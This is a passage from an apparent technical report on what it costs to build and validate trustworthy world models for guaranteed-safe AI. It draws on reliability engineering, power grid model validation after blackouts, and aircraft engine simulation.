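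Assuming that the two parts fail independently reduces 342,000 years of testing to 40 days, but nobody has tested that assumption. If both parts depend on a power supply that fails once in a million hours, the true failure rate is about a thousand times the claimed one, and testing each part on its own would not show this. If the engineers think there is even a 1% chance of such a shared cause, their best estimate of the failure rate rises from 1 to about 11 in a billion per hour.

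Butler and Finelli accept this kind of argument for hardware that wears out or breaks, if the parts have separate housings and power supplies and enough electrical isolation and shielding. They reject it for design errors, which come from human reasoning. Developers sometimes have three teams write the same program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs every second, the probability that the vote fails in a given hour is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be anywhere from zero to about 1% if they don't. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence predicts.

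A long record without joint failures doesn't show that versions fail independently either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for a century and most likely never see a joint failure. They might then assume independence and claim a reliability about 300 times better than the real one.

World models contain both physical faults and design errors. A sticking valve is a physical fault, and physical separation is a good reason to treat two valves as independent. A missing equation is a design error, and two modelling teams may well leave out the same equation because they learned from the same textbooks. Having several teams or AI systems build models is probably worthwhile, but multiplying their error rates isn't justified.

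Engineers can also change the system so that it needs fewer assumptions. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that reliability analysis is tractable only if few components interact and their failures affect each other in simple ways, and that formal proof likewise requires a system designed for it. For the tank, a switch that cuts the heater when the ventilation stops may cost much less than a model of everything that happens in an unventilated room. This option is much less available for an ecosystem or a human body than for a machine.

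### Matching the evidence to the decision

Few decisions justify all of this work. Oberkampf and colleagues developed the Predictive Capability Maturity Model at Sandia to record how much of it a simulation project has done. It scores six elements:

- how faithfully the model represents the system's geometry
- the physics and material models
- code verification
- numerical error in the solutions
- validation
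- uncertainty quantification

Each element gets a score from 0 to 3. These scores are unrelated to Dalrymple and colleagues' levels of world model. For validation, the demand for measurements rises quickly with the score.

| Score | Typical use | Validation evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Low-consequence decisions, early scoping studies | Judgment, with few or no comparisons to measurements |
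| 1 | Moderate consequences, preliminary design | Measured accuracy for outputs that aren't directly relevant to the application |
| 2 | High consequences, final design | Measured accuracy for some key outputs, in component and whole-system tests, with some peer review |
| 3 | High consequences, certification that rests mainly on the model | Measured accuracy for all important outputs under directly relevant conditions, with well-understood measurement errors and independent peer review |

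The "typical use" column is only guidance. Oberkampf and colleagues decided against basing the scale on how much risk a decision-maker will tolerate, because estimating the likelihood and consequences of failure in a complex system is itself expensive, and people differ in how much risk they accept. They also wanted to keep the description of the work done separate from the later judgment about whether it is enough. Swiler and Knupp, in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, describe setting target scores for the intended application, comparing them with the achieved scores and using the gaps to decide where to spend money.

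The cost of making the same code trustworthy therefore depends on how it will be used. A grid model that helps staff draft next year's maintenance plan might need scores around 1, while the same model might need 3s throughout if it is used to run an automatic controller. A price for a grid model means little unless the seller also states which decision the model will support.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a model is accurate. In an example from Oberkampf and colleagues, a project's analysts begin to account for variation in weld strength, which raises the score for uncertainty quantification from 0 to 1. The predictions are no more accurate than before, but the decision-maker now has some idea of how wrong they may be. The scores also depend on judgment. Hills, Witkowski and colleagues call the method an expert elicitation tool in *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability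 maturity model*, and Oberkampf and colleagues want people with detailed knowledge of the project to fill in the table. They warn those people against entering the status that would "look good" in a programme review.

A world model for guaranteed-safe AI belongs in the bottom row, because people would accept the AI system on the strength of a proof about the model. But even a score of 3 requires only measured accuracy under relevant conditions, not the error bound that a sound model needs. The relevant conditions are also hard to define when a planner may choose actions that no operator has tried. The cost of reaching a 3 is therefore probably a minimum for a world model rather than an estimate.

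### Validation beyond the tested conditions

Oberkampf and colleagues say that one benefit of simulation is that it can be used to assess safety in conditions nobody can test. Validation is also weakest in these conditions. For a score of 3 on physics, any extrapolation must rest on well-understood and well-accepted physical principles. Engineers can usually provide such principles for heat flow, but not for how electricity customers behave in a crisis.

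The National Academies distinguish twins with plentiful data from twins without. The twin of an aircraft engine can draw on sensor records from a whole fleet, and most decisions about the engine involve conditions that those records cover. A climate twin has to predict decades ahead from sparse observations, so it relies more on its equations. The distinction is less clear for a safety guarantee, because even an engine with excellent records has few records of the rare failures that the guarantee is about.

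In their 2024 report, the National Academies treat validation outside the range of existing data as an open research problem. They found that methods for judging accuracy are mathematically mature for some models, such as differential equations that describe a single component or one kind of physics, but less mature for models fitted to data and for systems that combine several kinds of physics. For surrogates, the committee found no general way to tell which approach extrapolates best except by trying them. It was more hopeful about simplified models that keep the structure of the original equations, because mathematicians can already bound their errors for some classes of system.

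Combining validated parts doesn't necessarily produce a validated whole. Modellers may calibrate an ocean model with observed winds and an atmosphere model with observed sea temperatures, then find that both behave differently once connected, because each now receives the other's errors. Conformance testing partly solves this, since conformant models of parts combine into a conformant whole. But the bounds on each part have to hold for every input the other parts may send it, including inputs that tests of the part alone didn't cover.

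Costs are also harder to estimate because, as the committee remarks, publicity about digital twins outweighs the evidence of success. It blames confusion about digital twins on misinformation and a lack of agreement between fields, and it found no common standards for reporting verification, validation and uncertainty. Many of the most advanced twins are custom-built and take considerable resources and expertise to deploy, so the price of one is a poor guide to the price of another. The committee wants developers to build rigorous checks into digital twins from the start, but concedes that doing so "will almost certainly slow progress". For a company with competitors, that delay adds to the cost of staff and experiments.

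## What have trustworthy models of power grids taken to build?

Failures of power grid models are well documented in public, because large blackouts usually lead to official investigations and US regulators require companies to compare their models with measurements. The costs of the models are much less well documented. The latest US government estimates cover the paperwork for testing grid models but not the tests themselves.

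### From power flow to waveforms

Engineers use three main kinds of grid model, which differ in how fast a change they can describe.

A *power-flow* model describes a grid in a steady state. It calculates the voltage at every point and the power on every line from what each power station produces and each customer uses. Planners use it to look for overloaded lines. It doesn't represent time, so it can't show how the grid gets from one steady state to another.

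Suppose a power station sends 0.9 units of power to a large grid over two identical lines, each of which can carry at most 1 unit. The power sent depends on δ, the angle by which the station's generator runs ahead of the rest of the grid:

*P* = *K* sin δ

*K* is the combined limit of the lines. With both lines in service, *K* is 2 and δ is about 27 degrees. If one line fails, *K* drops to 1 and the generator has to settle at about 64 degrees. A power-flow program calculates this new steady state, with the remaining line at 90% of its limit.

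An *electromechanical* model adds the inertia of the generator:

*M*δ″ = 0.9 − *K* sin δ

where *M* measures the inertia and δ″ is the acceleration of the angle. Just after the failure, the remaining line carries only 0.45 units while the turbine still delivers 0.9, so the generator speeds up. It is still moving when it reaches 64 degrees, and it overshoots. Past 116 degrees, the power on the line falls below 0.9 again and the generator speeds up further. Integrating the equation shows that the generator gains 0.13 units of energy on the way to 64 degrees, and that the line can take back only 0.06 before 116 degrees. So the generator falls out of step with the grid, although the power-flow program found nothing wrong. (This version ignores damping and automatic controls, which real programs include.)

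Most electromechanical programs use positive-sequence models, which treat the three phases of the grid as perfectly balanced and track only the size and angle of the voltage. An *electromagnetic transient* (EMT) model follows the voltage wave in each phase, along with the fast electronics that respond to it. This takes far more computing because the steps are shorter and each involves more equations. If an electromechanical program advances 4 milliseconds at a time, a 20-second simulation has 5,000 steps. An EMT program with 50-microsecond steps needs 400,000. Machine-learned surrogates might shorten these simulations, but for now planners tend to reserve EMT models for parts of the grid where they expect trouble, so they have to identify those parts beforehand.

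The safety specification determines what kind of model a guaranteed-safe grid controller needs. Energy dispatch, which ARIA lists among its later applications, could rely largely on power flow, but the example shows that power flow is not enough to guarantee that the grid will survive the sudden loss of a line.

### The western outage of August 1996

On the afternoon of 10 August 1996, the grid that covers western North America broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) reconstructed the event and tried to simulate it. They worked for the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest. The WSCC was the western utilities' coordinating council.

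A lot of power was flowing south to California that day. Two major lines were already out of service, and maintenance on a transformer had reduced the equipment available to support voltage. At 15:42:37, another major line sagged close to a tree and flashed over. The 1,300 megawatts it had been carrying moved to other lines and soon loaded some of the smaller ones to as much as 115% of their thermal rating. About five minutes later, a relay failure disconnected one of these smaller lines and another sagged into a tree. At about the same time, thirteen generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant began to trip one after another because their protection equipment malfunctioned.

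The loss of McNary set off slow swings in power and voltage, about one every four seconds. Automatic controls then raised output at other dams to replace McNary's power, mostly farther up the Columbia River, which put more load on lines that were already under strain. As voltage sank, the converters on a direct-current line to California reached their limits and started to swing as well. The swings grew until the main alternating-current link between Oregon and California disconnected at 15:48:52, a little over six minutes after the line had flashed over.

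Kosterev and colleagues started the simulation from conditions measured shortly before the break-up and entered the failures in the order they had occurred. They used the WSCC's standard database of data from individual utilities. In the simulation, the swings died away and voltage did not decline. The simulated dip in frequency after McNary tripped was only 60% as deep as the real one.

This error was worse than failing to predict which lines and generators would fail. The simulation already included those failures and was still wrong about whether the grid would hold together.

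No single error explained the difference. The engineers made five changes to the model:

- They replaced a simplified two-terminal model of the direct-current line with a detailed one that had all four terminals and the essential controls.
- They added the automatic controls that had raised output at three dams. Simulations of this kind usually leave those out.
- They took out the speed controls of large steam turbines, because such plants can take minutes to respond to a drop in frequency. The simulated dip then matched the recording closely.
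- They added the voltage controls of power stations on the lower Columbia. At one plant, this meant representing something a human operator had done.
- They replaced the standard customer loads with a mixture that included electric motors, because people were running air conditioning and irrigation that Saturday.

Much of the missing information concerned control settings and operating practice. Nobody could have derived it from the laws of electricity, and often only the plant's owner was likely to know it.

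With these changes, the simulated grid became unstable in much the same way as the real one. The table compares the voltage swings at one point near the Oregon–California border. Negative damping means the swings grow.

| Stage | Recorded | Simulated after the changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the swings | 0.266 Hz, 0% damping | 0.247 Hz, 0% damping |
| After the dams raised output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
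| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

A damping ratio of ζ makes each swing about e^(−2πζ) times as large as the one before. If these percentages are damping ratios, as is usual, the real swings were growing by about 61% per cycle just before the break-up, and the simulated ones by about 49%. The simulation was close enough to identify the causes of the outage, but its error is in the wrong direction for a safety guarantee, because the real grid was failing faster than the simulated one.

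The close fit is also weak evidence that the model would predict the next outage, because the engineers changed the loads when the simulation still had too much damping and then compared the result with the same event. NASPI's *System Model Validation* (2013), a set of slides from an industry group that promotes synchronised grid measurements, says that engineers can tune load models to reproduce past events accurately, but that those models predict future loads "only in principle, and not in detail".

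The work was still useful. Western utilities adopted the changes on an interim basis in studies of how much power they could safely send between regions. BPA also used the results to choose grid improvements, such as faster switching of equipment that supports voltage.

### Compulsory tests

The failure of BPA's models also changed what plant owners had to do. The western council introduced performance tests for power plants, with compulsory updates every five years, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) by the US National Committee of CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers. PNNL, a US government laboratory, doubted in its report on the outage that voluntary organisations could keep up this work while they depended on utility staff. After another large blackout in August 2003, investigators called for regional councils to check their model data against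 the grid's actual performance.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) now writes compulsory standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve. FERC approved two that required generator owners to give grid planners verified models of their generators' controls (Federal Register, 2014). MOD-026-1 covered the controls that regulate a generator's voltage, and MOD-027-1 covered those that regulate its turbine. NERC planned to phase in both standards over ten years.

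Small generators were exempt. In eastern North America, the threshold was 100 megavolt-amperes (roughly 100 megawatts). New England's grid operator argued for 20. FERC kept the higher figure but allowed planners to demand a review of a smaller generator's voltage controls if its simulated response didn't match its measured one. The operator objected that a disturbance would have to happen before anyone could find the mismatch. FERC conceded that the rule relied on such events but thought minor local ones would provide enough evidence.

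FERC did not extend this right to turbine controls. NERC had explained that how these controls respond is not consistent from one event to another, and an electricity company added that a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong. A world model that predicts only one response can't be right about a generator that responds differently each time. A sound overapproximation could include the whole range of responses, but somebody would have to find out how wide that range is, and these standards don't require owners to do so.

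A single standard, MOD-026-2, has since replaced both. It took effect on 1 April 2026, together with MOD-033-3, which covers models of whole regions (ReliabilityFirst, *RF Compliance Program Update Letter*, 2026). ReliabilityFirst is one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards. According to *MOD-026-2 Updates* (Perez, 2026), the owner of a new plant has 365 days to supply a validated model and 180 days to update it after any change that alters the plant's dynamic response. Otherwise, the owner has to revalidate the model every ten years, twice the interval for western plants after 1996. Most of these duties don't become mandatory until April 2029.

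Planners have to compare both the power-flow model and the dynamic model of a whole region with real behaviour at least once every 24 months, according to FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026). Regular comparison matters even if nobody makes a large change. *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (Allen and Kosterev, 2013) describes how models drift away from the real grid as new loads and generators appear, and how small discrepancies that seemed insignificant add up.

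NERC defines validation in much the same way as the National Academies but uses "model verification" differently, to mean checking that the model's structure and settings match the documents for the installed equipment. Neither definition includes a maximum error. *Verification and Validation of Dynamic Models and Data* (2025), a late draft of NERC's MOD-026-2, leaves it to planners to decide what makes a model acceptable.

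The draft also allows quite gentle tests. An owner can validate a plant's turbine or power controls with a staged test or a recorded disturbance. The disturbance only has to move the grid's frequency from its normal 60 hertz by 0.04 hertz in the east, or 0.08 in the west and Texas. That is enough to show that a plant responds in the right direction and at about the right speed, but planners would have to extrapolate a lot to predict what the plant will do as the grid collapses.

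### What the US cost estimates leave out

FERC's 2026 order estimates the additional burden of five standards that concern grid models and the data for them.

| Standard | Responses per year | Hours per year | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MOD-026-2 (models of plants and other equipment) | 2,445 | 27,312 | $1.73 million |
| MOD-032-2 (data for planning models) | 3,068 | 26,704 | $1.70 million |
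| MOD-033-3 (validation of regional models) | 244 | 1,952 | $0.12 million |
| IRO-010-6 and TOP-003-8 (data for grid operators) | 8,160 | 65,280 | $4.15 million |
| Total | 13,917 | 121,248 | $7.70 million |

This is about the working time of 60 full-time employees. The figure is so low because FERC is estimating only annual review and record-keeping. Under MOD-026-2, it allows each generator owner 12 hours a year, at a cost of $762. FERC doesn't claim that this is enough time to test a power station and fit a model to the results, and nobody could do that in 12 hours.

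The order counts 1,834 generator owners. If the average owner spent only $10,000 on tests and modelling in each ten-year round, the national total would be about $18 million, slightly more than FERC's estimate for MOD-026-2 over ten years. The real figure is probably much higher, because an owner may have many plants and each one needs its own measurements. However, the draft lets an owner with identical conventional generators of up to 350 megavolt-amperes at the same site validate one of them per ten-year period and use the result for the rest.

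Much of the work seems to be finding out what is installed. The equipment manufacturer GE Vernova writes in *NERC MOD-026-2 requirements* that tracking down software versions, control settings and equipment revisions can take significantly longer than the disturbance test, especially at plants that have had several upgrades. As a vendor, GE Vernova has some reason to emphasise the difficulty, but the same kind of information was missing in 1996.

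Specialist staff are scarce as well. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* reports that many companies face long waits for the outside vendors who do required testing and other compliance work. Williams's *Upcoming Changes to MOD-026 and MOD-027* describes overreliance on these vendors as a risk, particularly for smaller owners, who may have a model that meets the standard but no employee who understands the model.

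### Power plants that run on software

Solar farms, batteries and most modern wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose behaviour depends on software. According to FERC's order, most inverters track the grid's voltage within milliseconds and react almost instantly. Some cut their output or disconnect when voltage or frequency changes, because nobody has configured them to support the grid.

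Engineers could model older generators with some confidence because their electromagnetic behaviour follows well-established principles. *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, from MRO, another of NERC's regional bodies, contrasts this with inverters, whose models did not reflect their actual behaviour. Physical laws are much less help in modelling an inverter, because its behaviour depends on how its manufacturer programmed it and may change after a firmware update.

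MRO's *NERC Level 2 Alert on Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies* describes ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly reduced their output. The reductions totaled nearly 15,000 megawatts, about 10,000 of them between 2020 and 2024. Two well-known disturbances of this kind occurred near Odessa, Texas, in 2021 and 2022. MRO names inadequate models and studies as the main causes. According to NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), the planning process had not predicted these major events, and NERC could not replicate them in its own studies.

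NERC had trouble even finding out how bad the models were. In June 2024, it told owners to submit data about their plants by 2 September. So few responded that NERC extended the deadline to 1 November, according to its *Inverter Based Resource Modeling Deficiencies Aggregated Report*. MRO's *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficincies* [sic] summarises the findings and attributes many of the problems to a lack of ownership, accountability and technical rigour. These are failures of organisation, so better simulation software would not fix them. A world model that depends on information from hundreds of companies could easily have the same failures.

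In 2023, FERC had already ordered NERC, in Order No. 901, to write standards on data sharing, model validation, planning studies and the performance of inverter-based plants. Texas RE's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* (2026) reports that FERC had approved the standards on performance and monitoring by July 2025 and the modelling standards, including MOD-026-2, in February 2026. The standards on planning and operational studies were still to come. Most duties under the new plant-model standard will therefore become mandatory 13 years after 2016, when NERC's count of disturbances begins.

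The new standard requires EMT models of inverter-based plants, but exempts existing plants if the manufacturer no longer supports such a model. Six US grid operators asked FERC to remove this exemption. They argued that positive-sequence models alone are inadequate for grids with many inverters, and that planners lack the knowledge and access to build the missing models. NERC replied that owners without the manufacturer's help would have to deliberately stress their plants to see how they react to large disturbances, which would be costly and could endanger the grid. It suggested using generic models with settings from similar plants.

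FERC sided with NERC and expects the number of exempt plants to be limited. That compromise may be sensible for planning, but a proof that covers an exempt plant would rely on another plant's settings, and an experiment to confirm those settings might cause the sort of event the proof is meant to rule out.

Some useful checks need no experiment. For example, a simulated grid in a steady state should stay there if nothing disturbs it. Perez describes how the Texas grid operator ERCOT now runs this test for 20 seconds, where 3 to 5 seconds were often enough for older power stations, and rejects models that drift. The test takes only computing time and catches models that are plainly broken, but a model with the wrong protection settings could still pass.

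### The Iberian blackout and its missing data

Good recordings made it possible to repair the western model after 1996. Investigators of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 had a harder time. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel, which published its final report in March 2026. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the panel attributed the blackout to a "perfect storm of multiple factors", including the Iberian system's inability to control excessive voltage. ENTSO-E (2026) describes voltage rising fast and generators disconnecting in a cascade, and calls the event the first of its kind.

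According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025), the panel's interim report described conditions earlier in the day as typical for spring in south-west Spain, with renewable output following its usual pattern. An engineer who defined a model's domain of validity by weather and renewable output might well have concluded that the day fell within it.

The panel also had significant difficulty getting high-quality data from several local network operators and generating companies, according to Modern Power Systems. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the final report's statement that "some data remain missing", particularly on generators that tripped before the blackout, and questions how complete the panel's diagram of root causes can be. Digital Substation's trade summary adds that there were too few synchronised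 measuring devices to fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the collapse.

With gaps like these, engineers may be able to fit several models to the same blackout. In one model, voltage might rise because a generator disconnected too early, and in another because a generator stayed connected but absorbed too little reactive power, the part of the power flow that supports or lowers voltage. Both models could match the surviving records and still predict different outcomes for the next event. ENTSO-E's recommendations include better monitoring and closer data exchange, which would help engineers choose between such models.

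### Grid twins and the standard of evidence

Britain's Virtual Energy System and the EU's TwinEU are large programmes that aim to connect digital twins belonging to different organisations. They could help with data exchange, which was a serious problem in Spain. But their budgets would be a poor estimate of what a trustworthy grid model costs, because money spent on connecting models does not cover the tests the models depend on. In the US, at least, the owners of plants and lines pay for most of that testing.

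People already rely on grid models to decide what equipment to buy, where to put it, and how to use it over periods from seconds to years, according to NASPI. But the evidence behind the models falls short of what a proof would need. On Oberkampf and colleagues' scale for validation, US practice looks like a 2 out of 3. A 3 would require tests under directly relevant conditions, which for a guarantee against blackouts include the conditions in a grid that is about to collapse.

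A coarser safety model could avoid some of this work. It could assume that any solar farm in an area might disconnect whenever voltage strays outside a narrow band, rather than predict how each inverter reacts. Engineers would then need to know how large the farms are, but not what software they run. The controller would have to keep enough reserve power to survive every combination of disconnections the model allows. NERC's ten disturbances averaged about 1,500 megawatts each, but a guarantee has to cover the largest possible loss, and keeping reserves for the simultaneous loss of every solar farm in a region could be unaffordable. To justify smaller reserves, engineers would have to show that some combinations can't happen, which again requires trustworthy information about settings.

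The table gives the six items on which grid models can be compared with models in other fields.

| Item | Grid models |
| --- | --- |
| What the model covers | Steady flows, swings over seconds, or individual voltage waves, for anything from one plant to the whole of western North America |
| Money and staff time | $7.7 million and about 121,000 hours a year for paperwork under five US standards. FERC does not include tests or model-building. |
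| Measurements needed | Control settings and a staged test or recorded disturbance for each plant, plus synchronised recordings across the grid |
| Demonstrated error | In 1996, a simulated frequency dip 60% as deep as the real one and no break-up. After refitting to the same event, swings that grew by 49% per cycle instead of 61%. |
| Upkeep | Comparison of regional models with real behaviour every 24 months. New plant models every ten years, or within 180 days of a relevant change. |
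| Decisions the model is trusted to make | Investment, limits on power transfers and support for daily operation |

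## What have trustworthy models of aircraft engines taken to build?

Engine makers still can't simulate a complete aircraft engine well enough to do without most of their physical tests, even though an engine ought to be easier to model than a power grid. One company designs the engine, keeps drawings of every part and can run it on a test stand until it breaks. Regulators have accepted simulation in place of a test only for a few specific questions.

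People use "digital twin" for three kinds of engine model. A *design simulation* calculates the flow, heat and stress in an engine that may not exist yet, and engineers use it to choose between designs. A *health model* represents one engine in service using that engine's sensor readings, and airlines use it to plan maintenance. A model for *certification by analysis* produces calculations that a company gives a regulator in place of a physical test result. Only the health model is a digital twin by the National Academies' definition, because only it keeps taking in data from a particular engine.

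### Simulating the flow through an engine

Air enters a jet engine through the fan. Some of it bypasses the core of the engine and provides most of the thrust. The rest goes through a compressor, where alternating rows of rotating and stationary blades raise its pressure about fiftyfold. It then enters a combustion chamber, where it burns with fuel. The hot gas drives a turbine, which turns the compressor and the fan.

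Physicists have known the equations for this flow, the Navier–Stokes equations, since the nineteenth century. Solving them for turbulent flow takes a great deal of computation, because the eddies range from roughly the size of a blade down to a small fraction of a millimetre. *Towards Virtual Certification of Gas Turbine Engines With Performance-Portable Simulations* (Mudalige, Reguly and colleagues, 2022) explains that industry mostly solves equations for the average flow instead.

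Averaging loses information because the equations contain products of velocities, and the average of a product is not the product of the averages. If the air speed at some point alternates between 8 and 12 metres per second, the average speed is 10, but the average of the squared speed is 104, not 100. The extra 4 comes from the fluctuations, and the averaged equations can't determine it. Engineers have to estimate it with a turbulence model, a set of formulas partly fitted to experiments.

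The version of this method that needs the least computation treats the flow as steady and averages it around the engine between one row of blades and the next, so engineers can simulate a single gap between blades instead of a whole row. An unsteady version keeps the interaction between moving and stationary blades. It predicts performance much better, but a full ring of blades needs a mesh about a hundred times larger. A *large-eddy simulation* calculates the bigger eddies directly, which takes even more computation.

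*Vision 2030 Aircraft Propulsion Grand Challenge Problem*, by Anand, Medic and colleagues at engine makers, NASA and a software company, describes how far engineers can trust simulation results. Compressor simulations typically agree well with measurements at the design point, the condition for which engineers optimise the engine, and less well elsewhere, especially at lower speeds. Accurate, routine prediction of how close a compressor is to losing stable flow is "still out of reach". Near that limit, air separates from the blades instead of following their surfaces, and averaged turbulence models handle separation badly.

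A safety specification for an engine controller would probably forbid the compressor from stalling, so the verifier would rely on the model mainly near stall, where it is least accurate. Engineers deal with this weakness by combining simulations with design experience and historical rules. Most new compressors are also derivatives of older ones that the company has already measured.

Averaged models also mix the wakes behind blades too little, so the wakes stay too sharp, while a coarse mesh smears them out. According to Anand and colleagues, these opposite errors together produce a wide range of seemingly contradictory results. Refining the mesh, as good verification requires, may therefore worsen agreement with the experiment.

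Combustion is harder to model in some respects. Current simulations predict the temperature of the gas leaving the combustion chamber with reasonably high confidence, and usually capture how nitrogen oxide emissions change with the design. They are much less reliable for soot, because the front of the chamber produces 100 to 1,000 times as much soot as leaves it, and the rest burns up inside. If 99.9% of the soot burns up, a model that predicts 99.8% will predict twice the correct amount in the exhaust.

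Even so, Anand and colleagues credit these simulations with reducing the number of combustor rig tests over two decades, and expect further improvements to save the industry hundreds of millions of dollars in combustor testing. Designers still can't predict exactly how hot the gas near the turbine blades will be, so they send extra cooling air there, which makes the engine less efficient. As with the coarse model of the heated tank, designers give up more performance when they have to allow for a wider range of temperatures.

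### Measuring inside a running engine

Better validation would narrow the range, but the measurements are hard to get. A probe inside a high-pressure compressor blocks some of the flow, and small changes in blockage can have a large effect on performance. Experimenters therefore often report pressure and temperature at only a few points. Optical instruments disturb the flow less, but they need a window, which is hard to fit in a combustion chamber at full pressure.

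Engine makers usually test components separately, which lets them collect more detail, and then assemble them for a full engine test that yields very little detailed data. This leaves a gap in the evidence about how components affect each other. Anand and colleagues report that controlled experiments on a combustor joined to a turbine, for example, are difficult and rare. They think government agencies will probably have to build the rigs for such experiments.

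The engine's shape is uncertain as well. The clearance between a blade tip and the casing strongly affects compressor stability, and it changes as the metal heats up. Turbine surfaces get rougher with use. Manufacturing differences also make one engine behave differently from the next, so a company has to measure the engine it built even if it knows every dimension on the drawings.

### What ASiMoV achieved

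Rolls-Royce and several British universities set out to simulate a complete engine in a project called ASiMoV (Advanced Simulation and Modelling of Virtual Systems). ASiMoV began in 2018 with £14.7 million, according to *Rolls-Royce*, a page from EPCC, the supercomputing centre that co-led the project. EPSRC, a public research funder, provided £8.1 million of this, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Strategic Partnership in Computational Science for Advanced Simulation and Modelling*.

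The plan was to simulate flow, heat, mechanical stress and electromagnetic effects together. EPCC (2024) describes the overall goal as building tools accurate and reliable enough for "virtual certification", in which simulations would replace physical tests.

The main published result is a simulation by Mudalige and colleagues of the air flow through one component, a 10-row test compressor from the German aerospace centre DLR. It used a mesh of 4.58 billion points. One revolution took 5.5 hours on 65,536 processor cores, while Rolls-Royce's existing production set-up would have taken about 46 days on 8,000. The researchers put the improvement at roughly thirtyfold and attribute a factor of two or three to newer processors. Much of the rest came from running a separate simulation for each row of blades, with dedicated processors to pass the flow between the simulations.

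The simulation covered one revolution in 2,000 steps of 2.7 microseconds each, or about 5.5 milliseconds of engine time. At that speed, simulating one second would take about 1,000 hours, or six weeks. An engine takes several seconds to accelerate for take-off, and a verifier would want to consider many different accelerations.

A larger mesh also doesn't remove the turbulence problem. This simulation was unsteady, but it still used an averaged turbulence model. Mudalige and colleagues checked that the flow continued smoothly across the joins between blade rows, which is evidence that the joins work, but they did not compare the results with measurements from the compressor. They write that no validation database exists for models of this size, because such models have only just become possible. They also write that validation can only begin once the code runs at the necessary scale, so the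 expensive measurements had to wait for a fast simulation.

Very large simulations also create new verification problems. Programs often number mesh points with signed 32-bit integers, which reach only 2.1 billion. Such a program can pass every test on small meshes and fail on one with 4.58 billion points. EPCC built a tool that records how a program's variables grow in small runs and extrapolates to find where they will overflow. It found such bugs in several codes.

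A French group simulated more of an engine in greater detail. CERFACS's *First 360 degrees large eddy simulation of a full engine* describes a two-billion-cell model that covers the DGEN380 from the fan to the combustion chamber but, despite the title, leaves out the turbine. Simulating one turn of the fan took about five days on 14,400 cores, or 1.7 million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour).

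Claims to have simulated a "complete" engine need some care. EPCC's *New Prosperity Partnership to transform aviation carbon emissions* (2025) calls ASiMoV a partnership "to create and run the world's first complete gas turbine simulation". But ASiMoV's £17 million successor, VECTA, is still working towards simulating a complete jet engine by the end of its five years. In the early 2000s, Stanford researchers had already coupled simulations of a whole PW6000 engine at its design point, with limited interaction between components. Anand and colleagues think the engine makers didn't adopt those methods partly because the simulations were too large for routine design work.

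The same authors estimated how much computing different versions of a full engine simulation would need on ordinary processors in 2020. The last column applies an assumed price of one US cent per core-hour.

| What the simulation includes | Simulated time | Core-hours | Cost at one cent each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main flow, one slice of the engine | 0.1 seconds | 1 million | $10,000 |
| Main flow, full ring | 0.1 seconds | 10 million | $100,000 |
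| Bypass flow as well | 0.1 seconds | 10–100 million | $100,000–$1 million |
| Cooling, leaks and seals as well | 0.1 seconds | 100 million–1 billion | $1–10 million |
| A change in operating condition | 10 seconds | 10–100 billion | $100 million–$1 billion |

These prices are order-of-magnitude estimates for a single run, and Anand and colleagues expect better hardware, algorithms and machine learning to lower them. They still help to explain why ASiMoV concentrated on speed. HiPEAC's project description, *Advanced Simulation and Modelling of Virtual Systems*, estimates that each certification simulation would take a billion core-hours and that savings would be "many £millions" per engine programme. At a penny per core-hour, one simulation would cost £10 million, which could use up much of the saving.

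*Rolls-Royce and Ansys reduce simulation time for aero-engine development* (Sampson, 2023) reports that the two companies cut the simulation time for models of heat and stress in aircraft engines from over 1,000 hours to under 10. This is the companies' own claim, and it concerns speed rather than accuracy.

### Progress since 2014

In 2014, NASA's *CFD Vision 2030 Study* forecast what computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the simulation of fluid flow, would need to handle turbulent and burning flows reliably by about 2030. One of its four proposed challenges was to simulate an engine as it changes speed away from its design point.

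Chawner, Duque and colleagues report that a 2021 review found significant advances, but also that many of the CFD Vision 2030 study's original milestones were behind schedule. Chawner (2022), in *Progress Toward Realizing the CFD Vision 2030*, called the study's goals "generally aspirational".

Much of the recent progress on separated flow concerns wings. NASA set itself the goal of predicting an airliner's maximum lift as accurately as a certification flight test measures it, according to Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA). A wing near maximum lift is close to stalling, so engineers face some of the same physics as in a compressor. The magazine reports that in later comparisons, codes from government, industry and software companies gave consistent values for maximum lift, and several groups' results agreed closely as the groups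 refined their meshes.

But codes with the same turbulence model can give the same wrong answer. The comparisons also showed that simulations had to include the wind tunnel's geometric details. Otherwise, an engineer could blame the turbulence model for an error that came from the tunnel walls. NASA (2025) still lists tasks to finish before its programme fully meets the challenge.

### Health models of engines in service

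A health model can track an engine's condition without calculating every eddy in the airflow. It usually treats the engine as a chain of components, each with a few numbers for its condition, such as the compressor's efficiency. Given those numbers and the flight conditions, the model predicts what the sensors should read. As the engine wears, the readings drift from the predictions, and the software adjusts the condition numbers until the predictions match the readings again.

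For small changes, this amounts to solving

Δ*y* = *H* Δ*θ*

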